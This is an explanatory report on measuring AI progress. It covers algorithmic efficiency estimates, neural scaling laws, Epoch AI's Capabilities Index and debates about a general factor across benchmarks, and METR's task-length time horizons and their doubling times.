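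Most of the missing progress seems to come from changes that help large models more than small ones. The main example is the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as models got better. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a reconstructed total of 3,360-fold progress, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better way of dividing computation between model size and training data account for 88 percent of that total, measured in doublings. The extrapolation is long because none of the transformers in the experiments had more than about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

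It also shows that the yearly rate of efficiency gains depends on the model used for comparison. Suppose developers build ever larger models, all with one improvement that halves the computation needed. Each model is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer of the same size, so efficiency does not grow by that comparison. Compared with an LSTM, efficiency grows by 63 percent a year, because the LSTM becomes relatively less efficient as computing budgets grow. Part of what looks like better algorithms is therefore the effect of spending more on computing.

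Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a higher rate from a score that combines many AI tests, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b,

where b rises as algorithms improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, that is about 6 times a year. But k comes from just three families of Meta's Llama models, and it sits in the denominator of an exponent. One family gives 4 times a year and another 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

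The 2025 paper *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* makes a similar calculation from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It implies a gain of about 3.5 times a year, with a 95 percent range from 2 to 37 times.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data, and that altering some assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the data and model designs of 2019 with those of 2025 and found that data contributed more than model design. However, they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

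Estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months. Two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one, so the agreement among the three does not confirm them.

Most central estimates have training efficiency improving 2 to 6 times a year, so the computation needed for a given result halves every 5 to 12 months. Progress has probably been fast, but nobody has established its rate as exactly as the doubling time of the transistor count.

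### Predicting the next word and predicting a test score

The most regular link between computing and results in AI concerns a model's prediction error. Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, and its loss is a number that is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. Neural scaling laws describe how the loss falls. A typical one is

loss = L₀ + B/D^β + G/P^γ,

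where D is the amount of training data, P the number of parameters, and L₀ the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. B, G and the two exponents come from experiments.

Training takes a number of operations C roughly proportional to D × P. If the two exponents are equal and developers increase D and P by the same factor, D and P each grow as the square root of C, and the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−β/2). *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives 0.05 to 0.15 as the usual range for β/2. If β/2 is 0.1, ten times the computation removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times the computation. If β/2 is 0.05, halving it takes about a million times the computation.

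Independent teams can reproduce these curves. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093, within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that an earlier study found with similar data. The exponent is not universal, since a study with different data and a different way of dividing text into pieces found 0.154. Small experiments can also mislead. A 2020 scaling law implied that developers should put most additional computation into larger models, but a 2022 revision showed that data should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the 2020 law at 2023 budgets would have taken 3.7 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

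A lower loss usually comes with better performance on tasks, but it does not tell us when a model will pass a particular test. As a simple illustration, suppose that each tenfold increase in computation multiplies a model's odds of answering a test question correctly by ten:

| Computation | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

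The rule is perfectly regular, but on a test of 100 questions the first model will usually get none right and the second about one. Nobody could tell from those two results whether the steep part of the curve was one step away or five. Ho and colleagues report that real scores tend to follow this kind of S-shaped curve and are especially hard to forecast before the steep part. Models that score zero can also differ greatly in ability. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both have scored zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was far more capable.

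A score that combines tests of different difficulty avoids some of this, because at any time scores on a few of the tests are rising steeply. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in their combined score from September 2024, and their forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They deliberately chose an unfavourable date, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that set a new record after that was a reasoning model.

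This was a fairly good result for a straight line, but it tested only a forecast of the average, not of any single task. It also shows that a scaling law for training loss leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models use when answering, which gives them much of their advantage.

### An index of record results

Douglas and Verstyuk tried to measure progress across all of machine learning. They built an index from 8,858 combinations of a task and a data set in Papers With Code, a public database of results. When someone breaks a record, the index rises by an amount that depends on the percentage improvement and on how many results people have submitted for that task. It also rises faster when people break more records relative to the number of tasks added in the past year.

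Machine-learning measures such as this index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, but the numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years. Computing resources, which Douglas and Verstyuk estimated from American investment and the price of computation, doubled about every two. To connect the three, they used a standard formula from economics:

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8,

where K is computing power, L the number of researchers and A a constant. They did not fit the exponents to the results. In the American research industry about 80 percent of the value produced goes to employees, and under the usual assumptions about competition this share gives the exponent for labour.

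With an exponent of 0.2, computing power has to double five times for output to double once. At two years per doubling, this takes ten years, which matches the papers and patents if the number of researchers stays the same. That number grew, so the match is less exact than it looks.

The index grew much faster than one doubling every ten years. Douglas and Verstyuk think the most plausible explanation is that AI took a growing share of all computing. As a rough sign of this, the chip designer Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. Growth in training computation also supports their explanation. For output to double every 2.5 to 3 years through computing alone, the computing power used for AI would have to double every 6 to 7 months. An earlier study found that the computation used to train record-setting models doubled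 about every six months between 2010 and 2022. However, the computation used for each new record-setting model can grow faster than the total for the field.

The index's doubling time is hard to interpret, partly because it depends on which measure researchers report. A rise in a program's accuracy from 98 to 99 percent counts as an improvement of about 1 percent. If the researchers had reported the error rate instead, the same progress would count as 50 percent, because the error fell from 2 percent to 1. The index also depends on how many new tasks and data sets people publish, so it partly measures the growth of the research field.

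If AI's growing share of computing explains the faster progress, that part of the growth has a limit, because the share cannot exceed 100 percent. From 18 percent, it could double only about two and a half more times. After that, computing power for AI could grow only as fast as total computing power.

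## Do AI capabilities rise together enough to share one score?

Models that do well on one AI benchmark usually do well on others, so a single score gives a fair summary of how today's models compare. The cause of this correlation is much less clear. Models may have one general ability, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at once, and either would produce much the same benchmark results.

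### Putting every model on one scale

Teachers have a similar problem when their students sit different exams, because 60 percent on a hard exam may be a better result than 80 percent on an easy one. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, addresses this by estimating students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same answers. Epoch AI applies the method to AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), treating each benchmark as a single exam question.

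Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α × (C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. If the two are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but different slopes:

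| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | Expected score at ECI 150 | Points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | about 13 |

A steep benchmark separates models well if their capability is close to its difficulty, but models far above that level all score near 100 percent, and those far below it all score near 0.

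The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models connect them. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and three models get these scores:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 73% |

Solving the formula for the gap between capability and difficulty gives

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α.

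1. The old model's gap is ln(0.27/0.73)/0.1, or about −10, so it is 10 points below the difficulty of the easy test.
2. The middle model is 20 points above the difficulty of the easy test, and therefore 30 points above the old model.
3. The middle model is also 10 points below the difficulty of the hard test, so the hard test is 30 points harder than the easy one.
4. The new model is 10 points above the difficulty of the hard test. That puts it 20 points above the middle model and 50 points above the old one.

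The formula also predicts that the new model would get 98 percent on the easy test and the old model 2 percent on the hard one. Because these scores are so close to the maximum and minimum, neither test alone could measure the gap between the models well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index joins nearly 40 benchmarks in this way, so that models can still be compared after individual benchmarks saturate.

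In the example, the new model's estimated lead over the old one depends on the middle model's scores. If the middle model's training data had included questions from the hard test, and it had scored 50 percent instead of 27, the hard test would appear 10 points easier and the new model's lead would shrink from 50 points to 40. One model's inflated score can therefore lower the estimate for another. The real index has many such connections, which limits the effect of any one inflated score, but Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively.

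The scores alone do not determine the size of a point or where the scale starts. If both slopes in the example were 0.2, every gap would be half as large, but the predicted scores would stay the same. Epoch therefore sets the scale by convention, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. This makes the ECI at best an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, and only if its points are equal units.

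Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so an old model's value can change slightly when other models get new results. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent. It doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend in the index comes from the benchmark results. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method with funding from Google DeepMind, call it an early attempt.

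### Fourteen points a year

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 at its release in March 2023. The record reached 150 by August 2025 with GPT-5 and 162 by June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the record-setting models without reasoning. If the newer trend continues, the next record-setting model should score about 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90 percent range from 164 to 174.

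A 14-point gain on the index raises a model's score from 50 to 95 percent on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, but only from 50 to 75 percent on one with WeirdML's. The same rate of progress on the index therefore predicts very different changes in individual scores, even if every model fits the formula perfectly.

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, puts the acceleration at a slightly different date, April 2024, when the record began to rise 90 percent faster. Epoch's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after. The earlier analysis looked for a turning point in one series of records going back to December 2021, although estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. The newer analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch counts every model after February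 2025 as a reasoning model, so the two lines overlap for only about five months and cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other changes around the same time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress sped up on each of four measures. It fitted several possible curves to earlier data and checked how well each one predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

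The fourth measure, an index from the second version of WeirdML, rose at the same pace throughout. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. The index also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace might not have shown up.

The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for correct answers. The acceleration may therefore be smaller for tasks such as giving legal advice, where correctness is harder to check. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* raises a different objection, that the ECI and the time horizon may share a measurement error because people design benchmarks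 in response to existing models. If so, the two accelerations do not confirm each other.

Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but they cannot show which field has advanced fastest over several years. This is because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The separate scores can still show a sudden jump in one field, or that one company's models are unusually good at it.

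### How closely do the scores agree?

If one number is to describe a model, different benchmarks should rank models in roughly the same order. Rank correlation measures this agreement. It is 1 if two benchmarks give the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Epoch AI found a median of 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Its notes on the analysis swap these two figures, apparently by mistake.) The overall median was 0.73.

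If abilities follow a bell curve, two tests with a correlation of 0.68 disagree on which of two randomly chosen models is better about one time in four. At a correlation of 0.79, they disagree about one time in five. So knowing that two benchmarks belong to the same category helps surprisingly little.

The ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, partly because Epoch calculates it from them. For one benchmark the correlation is only 0.46, so that benchmark's own score is a better guide to performance on that kind of task.

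Principal component analysis describes the agreement among many tests at once. Its first component is the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, the next component accounts for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, and r is positive, the first component's share of the variation is

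share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

Four tests with correlations of 0.9 give 92.5 percent. Under this formula, the percentage also depends on the number of tests, so any comparison across studies has to account for that number. If the tests are uncorrelated, each component accounts for 25 percent of the variance with four tests, but only 2.5 percent with forty.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component of the data behind the ECI accounts for about half of the variation. That is a large share for so many benchmarks, and similar to the 40 to 60 percent that the first component typically accounts for in tests of human intelligence. All the main benchmarks have positive and fairly similar weights in it, from 0.19 for the hardest mathematics problems to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, as one would expect if it measures general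 capability. However, Epoch had to fill gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, which may make the results look tidier than they are.

Only one other component stood out from random noise, and it was borderline. It had positive weights for tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long series of steps, and negative weights for vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst could not think of a good name for it until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

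Anthropic has concentrated on models that write software and carry out long tasks, which fits the pattern. The pattern suggests that a developer can improve some abilities more than others. But five models from one company also share data and training methods, and a borderline result in an incomplete data set is weak evidence for a separate ability.

### Is the common factor getting weaker?

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the common factor was strongest around 2023 and has since weakened. He grouped models by release date and analysed four tests in each period: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

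| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all trained ever larger models on more text, which improved their capabilities together. Developers then began to specialise, and reasoning models in particular gained more on difficult problems than on questions that mainly test knowledge.

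This explanation is plausible, but the fall from 92 to 64 percent is hardly evidence for it, because the last group has only four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component of about 60 percent on average. The 64 percent is therefore close to what unrelated tests would give, but it doesn't show that the tests are unrelated, because results can vary widely with only four models. Krakauer treats the result as descriptive. To look for further factors, he shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times and checked whether the real components were larger than the shuffled ones. He could not run this check on the last group, and in every other group he tried, only the first component passed.

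The comparison between the middle two periods is better. It includes a fifth test, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and seven models in each period. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 to 77 percent, but the average score also rose from 59 to 80 percent. As models get closer to the maximum score, the differences between them become smaller and depend more on chance, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. With only fourteen models, it is hard to tell this effect from specialisation.

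Krakauer also removed the common factor from the scores and found that seven of the ten pairs of tests were then negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off in which models get better at one kind of task at the expense of another. But removing the common factor produces negative correlations automatically, because a model that does better on some tests than its overall level would suggest has to do worse on others. With five equally weighted tests, the average correlation should be about −0.25 even without any trade-off.

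Scores in competition mathematics and graduate science still went together, as did those in school arithmetic and programming, which suggests some structure below the general factor. But the link between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 between the middle two periods, so it may be specific to a particular set of models rather than a lasting relation between the two abilities.

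### Why do studies find one, two, three or four factors?

Krakauer found one factor using a shuffling test, and Epoch found one and perhaps a second. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and others found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) across 29 language models, and a September 2026 version of the ECI has four. These results do not necessarily contradict each other, because each study used different models and tests.

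One reason abilities correlate across models is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose two abilities are unrelated, but developers improve both by 10 points a year, and models released at the same time differ on each with a standard deviation of 5 points. If releases are spread evenly over one year, the two abilities have a correlation of 0.25. Over four years the correlation is 0.84, because most of the variation comes from the release date. This is higher than the 0.73 that Epoch found, even though the example has no common ability.

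The range of release dates a test covers also affects how closely it appears to agree with other tests. METR's time horizon results run from a 2019 model to one from late 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Another benchmark in Epoch's data covers only models released since December 2024, so its correlations with other tests tend to be lower, even if it measures much the same thing.

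Release date explains only part of why models' scores on different tests rise together. When Krakauer removed the upward trend over time from each test's scores, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 percent, still well above chance. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which he cites, found a common factor that accounted for 66 percent of the variation among 591 models. Model size may explain some of this pattern, because even models released in the same month can differ greatly in size, and larger models tend to do better on most tests.

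*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, examines construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A mathematics benchmark lacks it if, for instance, a model has memorised the answers but cannot solve similar problems. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores in earlier studies largely reflected model size, measured by the number of parameters.

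Kearns used results from a public leaderboard to build a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities influence its test scores, which also contain measurement error. Modelling the scores this way removed the dominant factor. The statistical model fitted the data better than standard factor analysis after allowing for its complexity, and it predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws.

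The general factor still describes a real pattern if making a model larger improves nearly every ability, because the abilities then rise together and a single score can track them. But that score would reflect what went into the model more than a general ability inside it. The transistor count was useful in a similar way while more and smaller transistors made nearly every program faster. Kearns's result is also harder to apply to the leading commercial models, because their developers usually keep the number of parameters secret.

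The choice of test-takers matters even more when some of them are people. The four-factor version of the ECI added nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. Most people get nearly all of the ARC-AGI puzzles right but do badly on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Even skilled people from outside the field score only 22 percent on those questions, slightly less than they would by guessing among the four options, while the best AI model in the data scores about 95 percent. Many models instead score high on the science questions and low on the puzzles.

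In the ECI formula, a test-taker with higher capability should score higher on every benchmark, whatever the benchmark's difficulty or slope. A single scale therefore cannot represent a model that does worse than people on the puzzles but better on the science questions.

The researchers instead scored each test-taker on four abilities, and let each benchmark depend on those abilities to different degrees. They named the four after the tests that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and older question-answering tests. They estimated that leading models in late August 2026 were above every human group on scientific knowledge, roughly level with a skilled generalist on long tasks, and probably above the average person but below experts on puzzles.

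The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability, which is good evidence that one is not enough once people are included. The evidence for exactly four is weaker. Only 6 percent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a result, and at first repeated runs of the calculation gave different sets of abilities. To get consistent answers, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on earlier ones in the same family. The fourth ability relies mainly on old tests that nobody had run on any leading model.

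The single scale works better for AI models alone, probably because most of them use similar designs and learn from overlapping text, so they tend to do well on the same tasks. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. Adding many such models to the data would probably weaken the common factor, even if no existing model changed.

### One ability, or many that developers pay for separately?

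Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers have enough money to work on all of these abilities.

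AI capabilities have sometimes risen separately and sometimes together. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models learned from large amounts of loosely selected text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Correlations between scores cannot show which of the two worlds we are in, but how developers achieve the gains offers some evidence. Anthropic's models turned out strong at programming and long tasks but not exceptional at advanced mathematics, which slightly favours the contingent world. Faster progress in fields with automatically checkable answers also supports it. Epoch gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if improving one skill reliably improved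 the rest. The spending is not conclusive evidence, however, because training on many specialised tasks could also produce a more general ability.

A direct test would be to write a benchmark for an unusual task, keep its questions out of the training data, and check whether a model's general score predicts its score on the new benchmark. But outsiders do not know what the models saw in training, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones may be a biased sample. Capabilities probably rise together only in part, with training on one task helping with related tasks but much less with others.

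The difference hardly matters for a forecast of average capability while developers can afford to improve everything. Epoch sees no limit in principle to how many tasks developers can add to the training data, and expects broad progress to continue as long as growth and investment pay for it. If investment slows, progress would probably slow in either case, but it would be spread differently across capabilities.

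Suppose developers have been improving each of 100 equally important abilities by 10 points a year. Their budget is then cut in half, and progress is proportional to spending. In the deep world, all 100 abilities improve by 5 points a year, so the general score still describes each of them. In the contingent world, developers might keep improving the 50 most profitable abilities by 10 points a year and stop work on the rest. The average also rises by 5 points a year, but a customer who needs one of the other 50 abilities gets no improvement.

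## Is the length of task an AI can complete the new Moore's law?

The length of task that AI systems can complete is the closest thing so far to a Moore's law for AI. It has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and it is measured in hours of human work, which are easier to interpret than points on Epoch's index. However, its doubling time has roughly halved since METR first published it, and most of the tests are now too easy to measure the best systems. Nearly all the evidence also comes from tasks that a computer can check.

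METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an Indian Express feature comparing METR's chart with Moore's law, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's results on the chart.

### How to read off a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the one file out of four that contains a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, takes eight hours.

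METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI system with tools for running code then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

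p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t))),

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the 50% time horizon and β the slope. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50 percent. The curve has the same shape as the one behind Epoch's index, but Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR gets it from people.

Suppose a system succeeds in 77 percent of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 35 percent of attempts at two-hour tasks.

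1. The logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is 1.21 at 15 minutes and −0.62 at two hours.
2. Two hours is three doublings of 15 minutes, so the logarithm falls by 1.83/3 = 0.61 per doubling. This is β, and METR's average on its own tasks is about 0.6.
3. The logarithm reaches zero, which means even odds, after 1.21/0.61 = 1.98 doublings. The 50% horizon is therefore 15 × 2^1.98, or about 59 minutes.
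4. At 80 percent success the logarithm is 1.39, which lies 2.28 doublings below the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time. The model usually needs less time than these horizons, because AI systems tend to be several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

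A model can consistently complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail others of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 percent is a low bar, since the main problem with generative AI has been its reliability, which a graph of 50 percent success does not address. This is a serious objection to using the horizon to judge which tasks one can safely hand over to an AI system. At a slope of 0.6, a system with a 16-hour horizon would reach 99 percent success only on tasks of about five minutes. METR has not measured 99 percent horizons, since a few faulty tasks would be enough to distort them. But Marcus's point is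 a weaker objection to the trend. If the slope stays the same from model to model, the horizons at all success rates double at the same pace, and Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 days at 50 percent and 213 days at 80 percent.

### Seven months, then less than four

The doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, comes from 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025, and has a 95 percent range of 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the models' results together. Among the 2024 models alone, the horizon seemed to double about every three months, but there were too few of them to rely on.

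In January 2026 METR published a revision called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, for a total of 228. The new doubling times depend on the starting year:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days means growing 3.6-fold a year, and doubling every 89 days means growing 17-fold. Some of the difference between the columns comes from the choice of tasks. On the revised set, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, although the models were the same. Recounting the transistors on an old chip would not have changed the slope of Moore's law in this way. METR considers the new set better but accepts that it measures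 a slightly different quantity.

On 3 March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, as it notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The mistake involved regularisation, which keeps a curve from following the data too closely, usually by making it flatter. If a system passes most of the tasks, a curve that is too flat reaches 50 percent at too long a task length, which overstates the horizon. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The correction hardly affects the trend. Even if only the newest horizons had fallen, and by the full 20 percent, the doubling time since 2024 would have risen from 89 days to about 93.

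METR published another update in November 2026, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, the same rate that the blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimated after the January revision. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget, but these figures do not yet show a slowdown.

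The original seven-month trend was therefore much too slow. Extending it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 gives about six hours for September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The reported work week is more than six times as long. The horizon doubled about five times in those 18 months, while the trend implied fewer than three doublings. By comparison, Moore's first forecast was wrong by one doubling in ten. The estimate of five doublings is rough because the new figure comes from press reports and a different set of tasks, but no plausible correction would make the seven-month trend fit.

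### The same measurement on nine benchmarks

Software might be a special case, so in July 2025 METR looked for the same trend in other domains. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* uses nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. For some benchmarks, scores were available separately for easy and hard questions, and METR could fit a curve to them. For the others it had only the overall score, so it assumed the curve had a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. For instance, if half of a benchmark's tasks take 15 minutes and half take two hours, an overall score of 56 percent implies a horizon of about an hour.

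| Kind of task | 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar rates |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | Measured by a different method | About 0.6 doublings a year |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

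The 50-fold gap in computer use may be a delay. It equals 5.6 doublings, which would take a little under two years at four months per doubling. METR also estimated that computer use was about two years behind. Clumsy tools may partly explain the gap, since one benchmark's developers traced 75 percent of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But this might not explain the equally poor results on another benchmark, where models can read the text of a web page directly.

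Driving also improves more slowly. At 0.6 doublings a year, performance improves eightfold in five years, while a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, so the gap between the two keeps widening.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. This gives some support to a general law, but the evidence is limited because several of the nine benchmarks cover closely related work and some of the human times are guesses. Assuming a slope of 0.6 can also distort the trend. It made growth look too fast on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where the true slope is much steeper.

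The choice of domains may matter more. METR suspects that people build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the nine covers.

### When longer is not harder

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. The link was strong on METR's original tasks, where the logarithm of the time people took accounted for about 83 percent of the variation in the models' average success rate.

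One explanation is that long tasks consist of many steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin the result. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that this implies a different curve from METR's. If a system has a 50 percent chance of completing an hour of work, and the same risk of failure in every further hour, its chance of completing eight hours is 0.5^8, or 0.4 percent. METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 gives 14 percent. Both curves are set to 50 percent at one hour, but their predictions for much longer tasks differ widely.

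The length of a video was a poor measure of how hard the questions about it were. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this shallow decline would put the model's 50% horizon at over 1,000 minutes, but that would not mean it could do 17 hours of work of any kind.

To check whether long videos contain more irrelevant material, METR ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks the relevant parts of each video. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by only about 0.9 percentage points, and the range of uncertainty included zero. This is probably because answering a question about a long video does not take many more steps than answering one about a short video.

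Price also fails as a measure of difficulty. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs with the fees that clients paid. OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive jobs, so a "price horizon" for such a model would be meaningless. The result surprised METR because the work resembles its own tasks.

On a set of graduate-level science questions, the time humans took to answer a question predicted whether an older model would get it right, but hardly predicted the results of a newer model that answered most of the questions correctly. METR therefore left out cases in which doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

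### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that a system usually fails to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and by early 2026 it had too few of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR urged people to take literally the group's warnings that the result was "extremely noisy".

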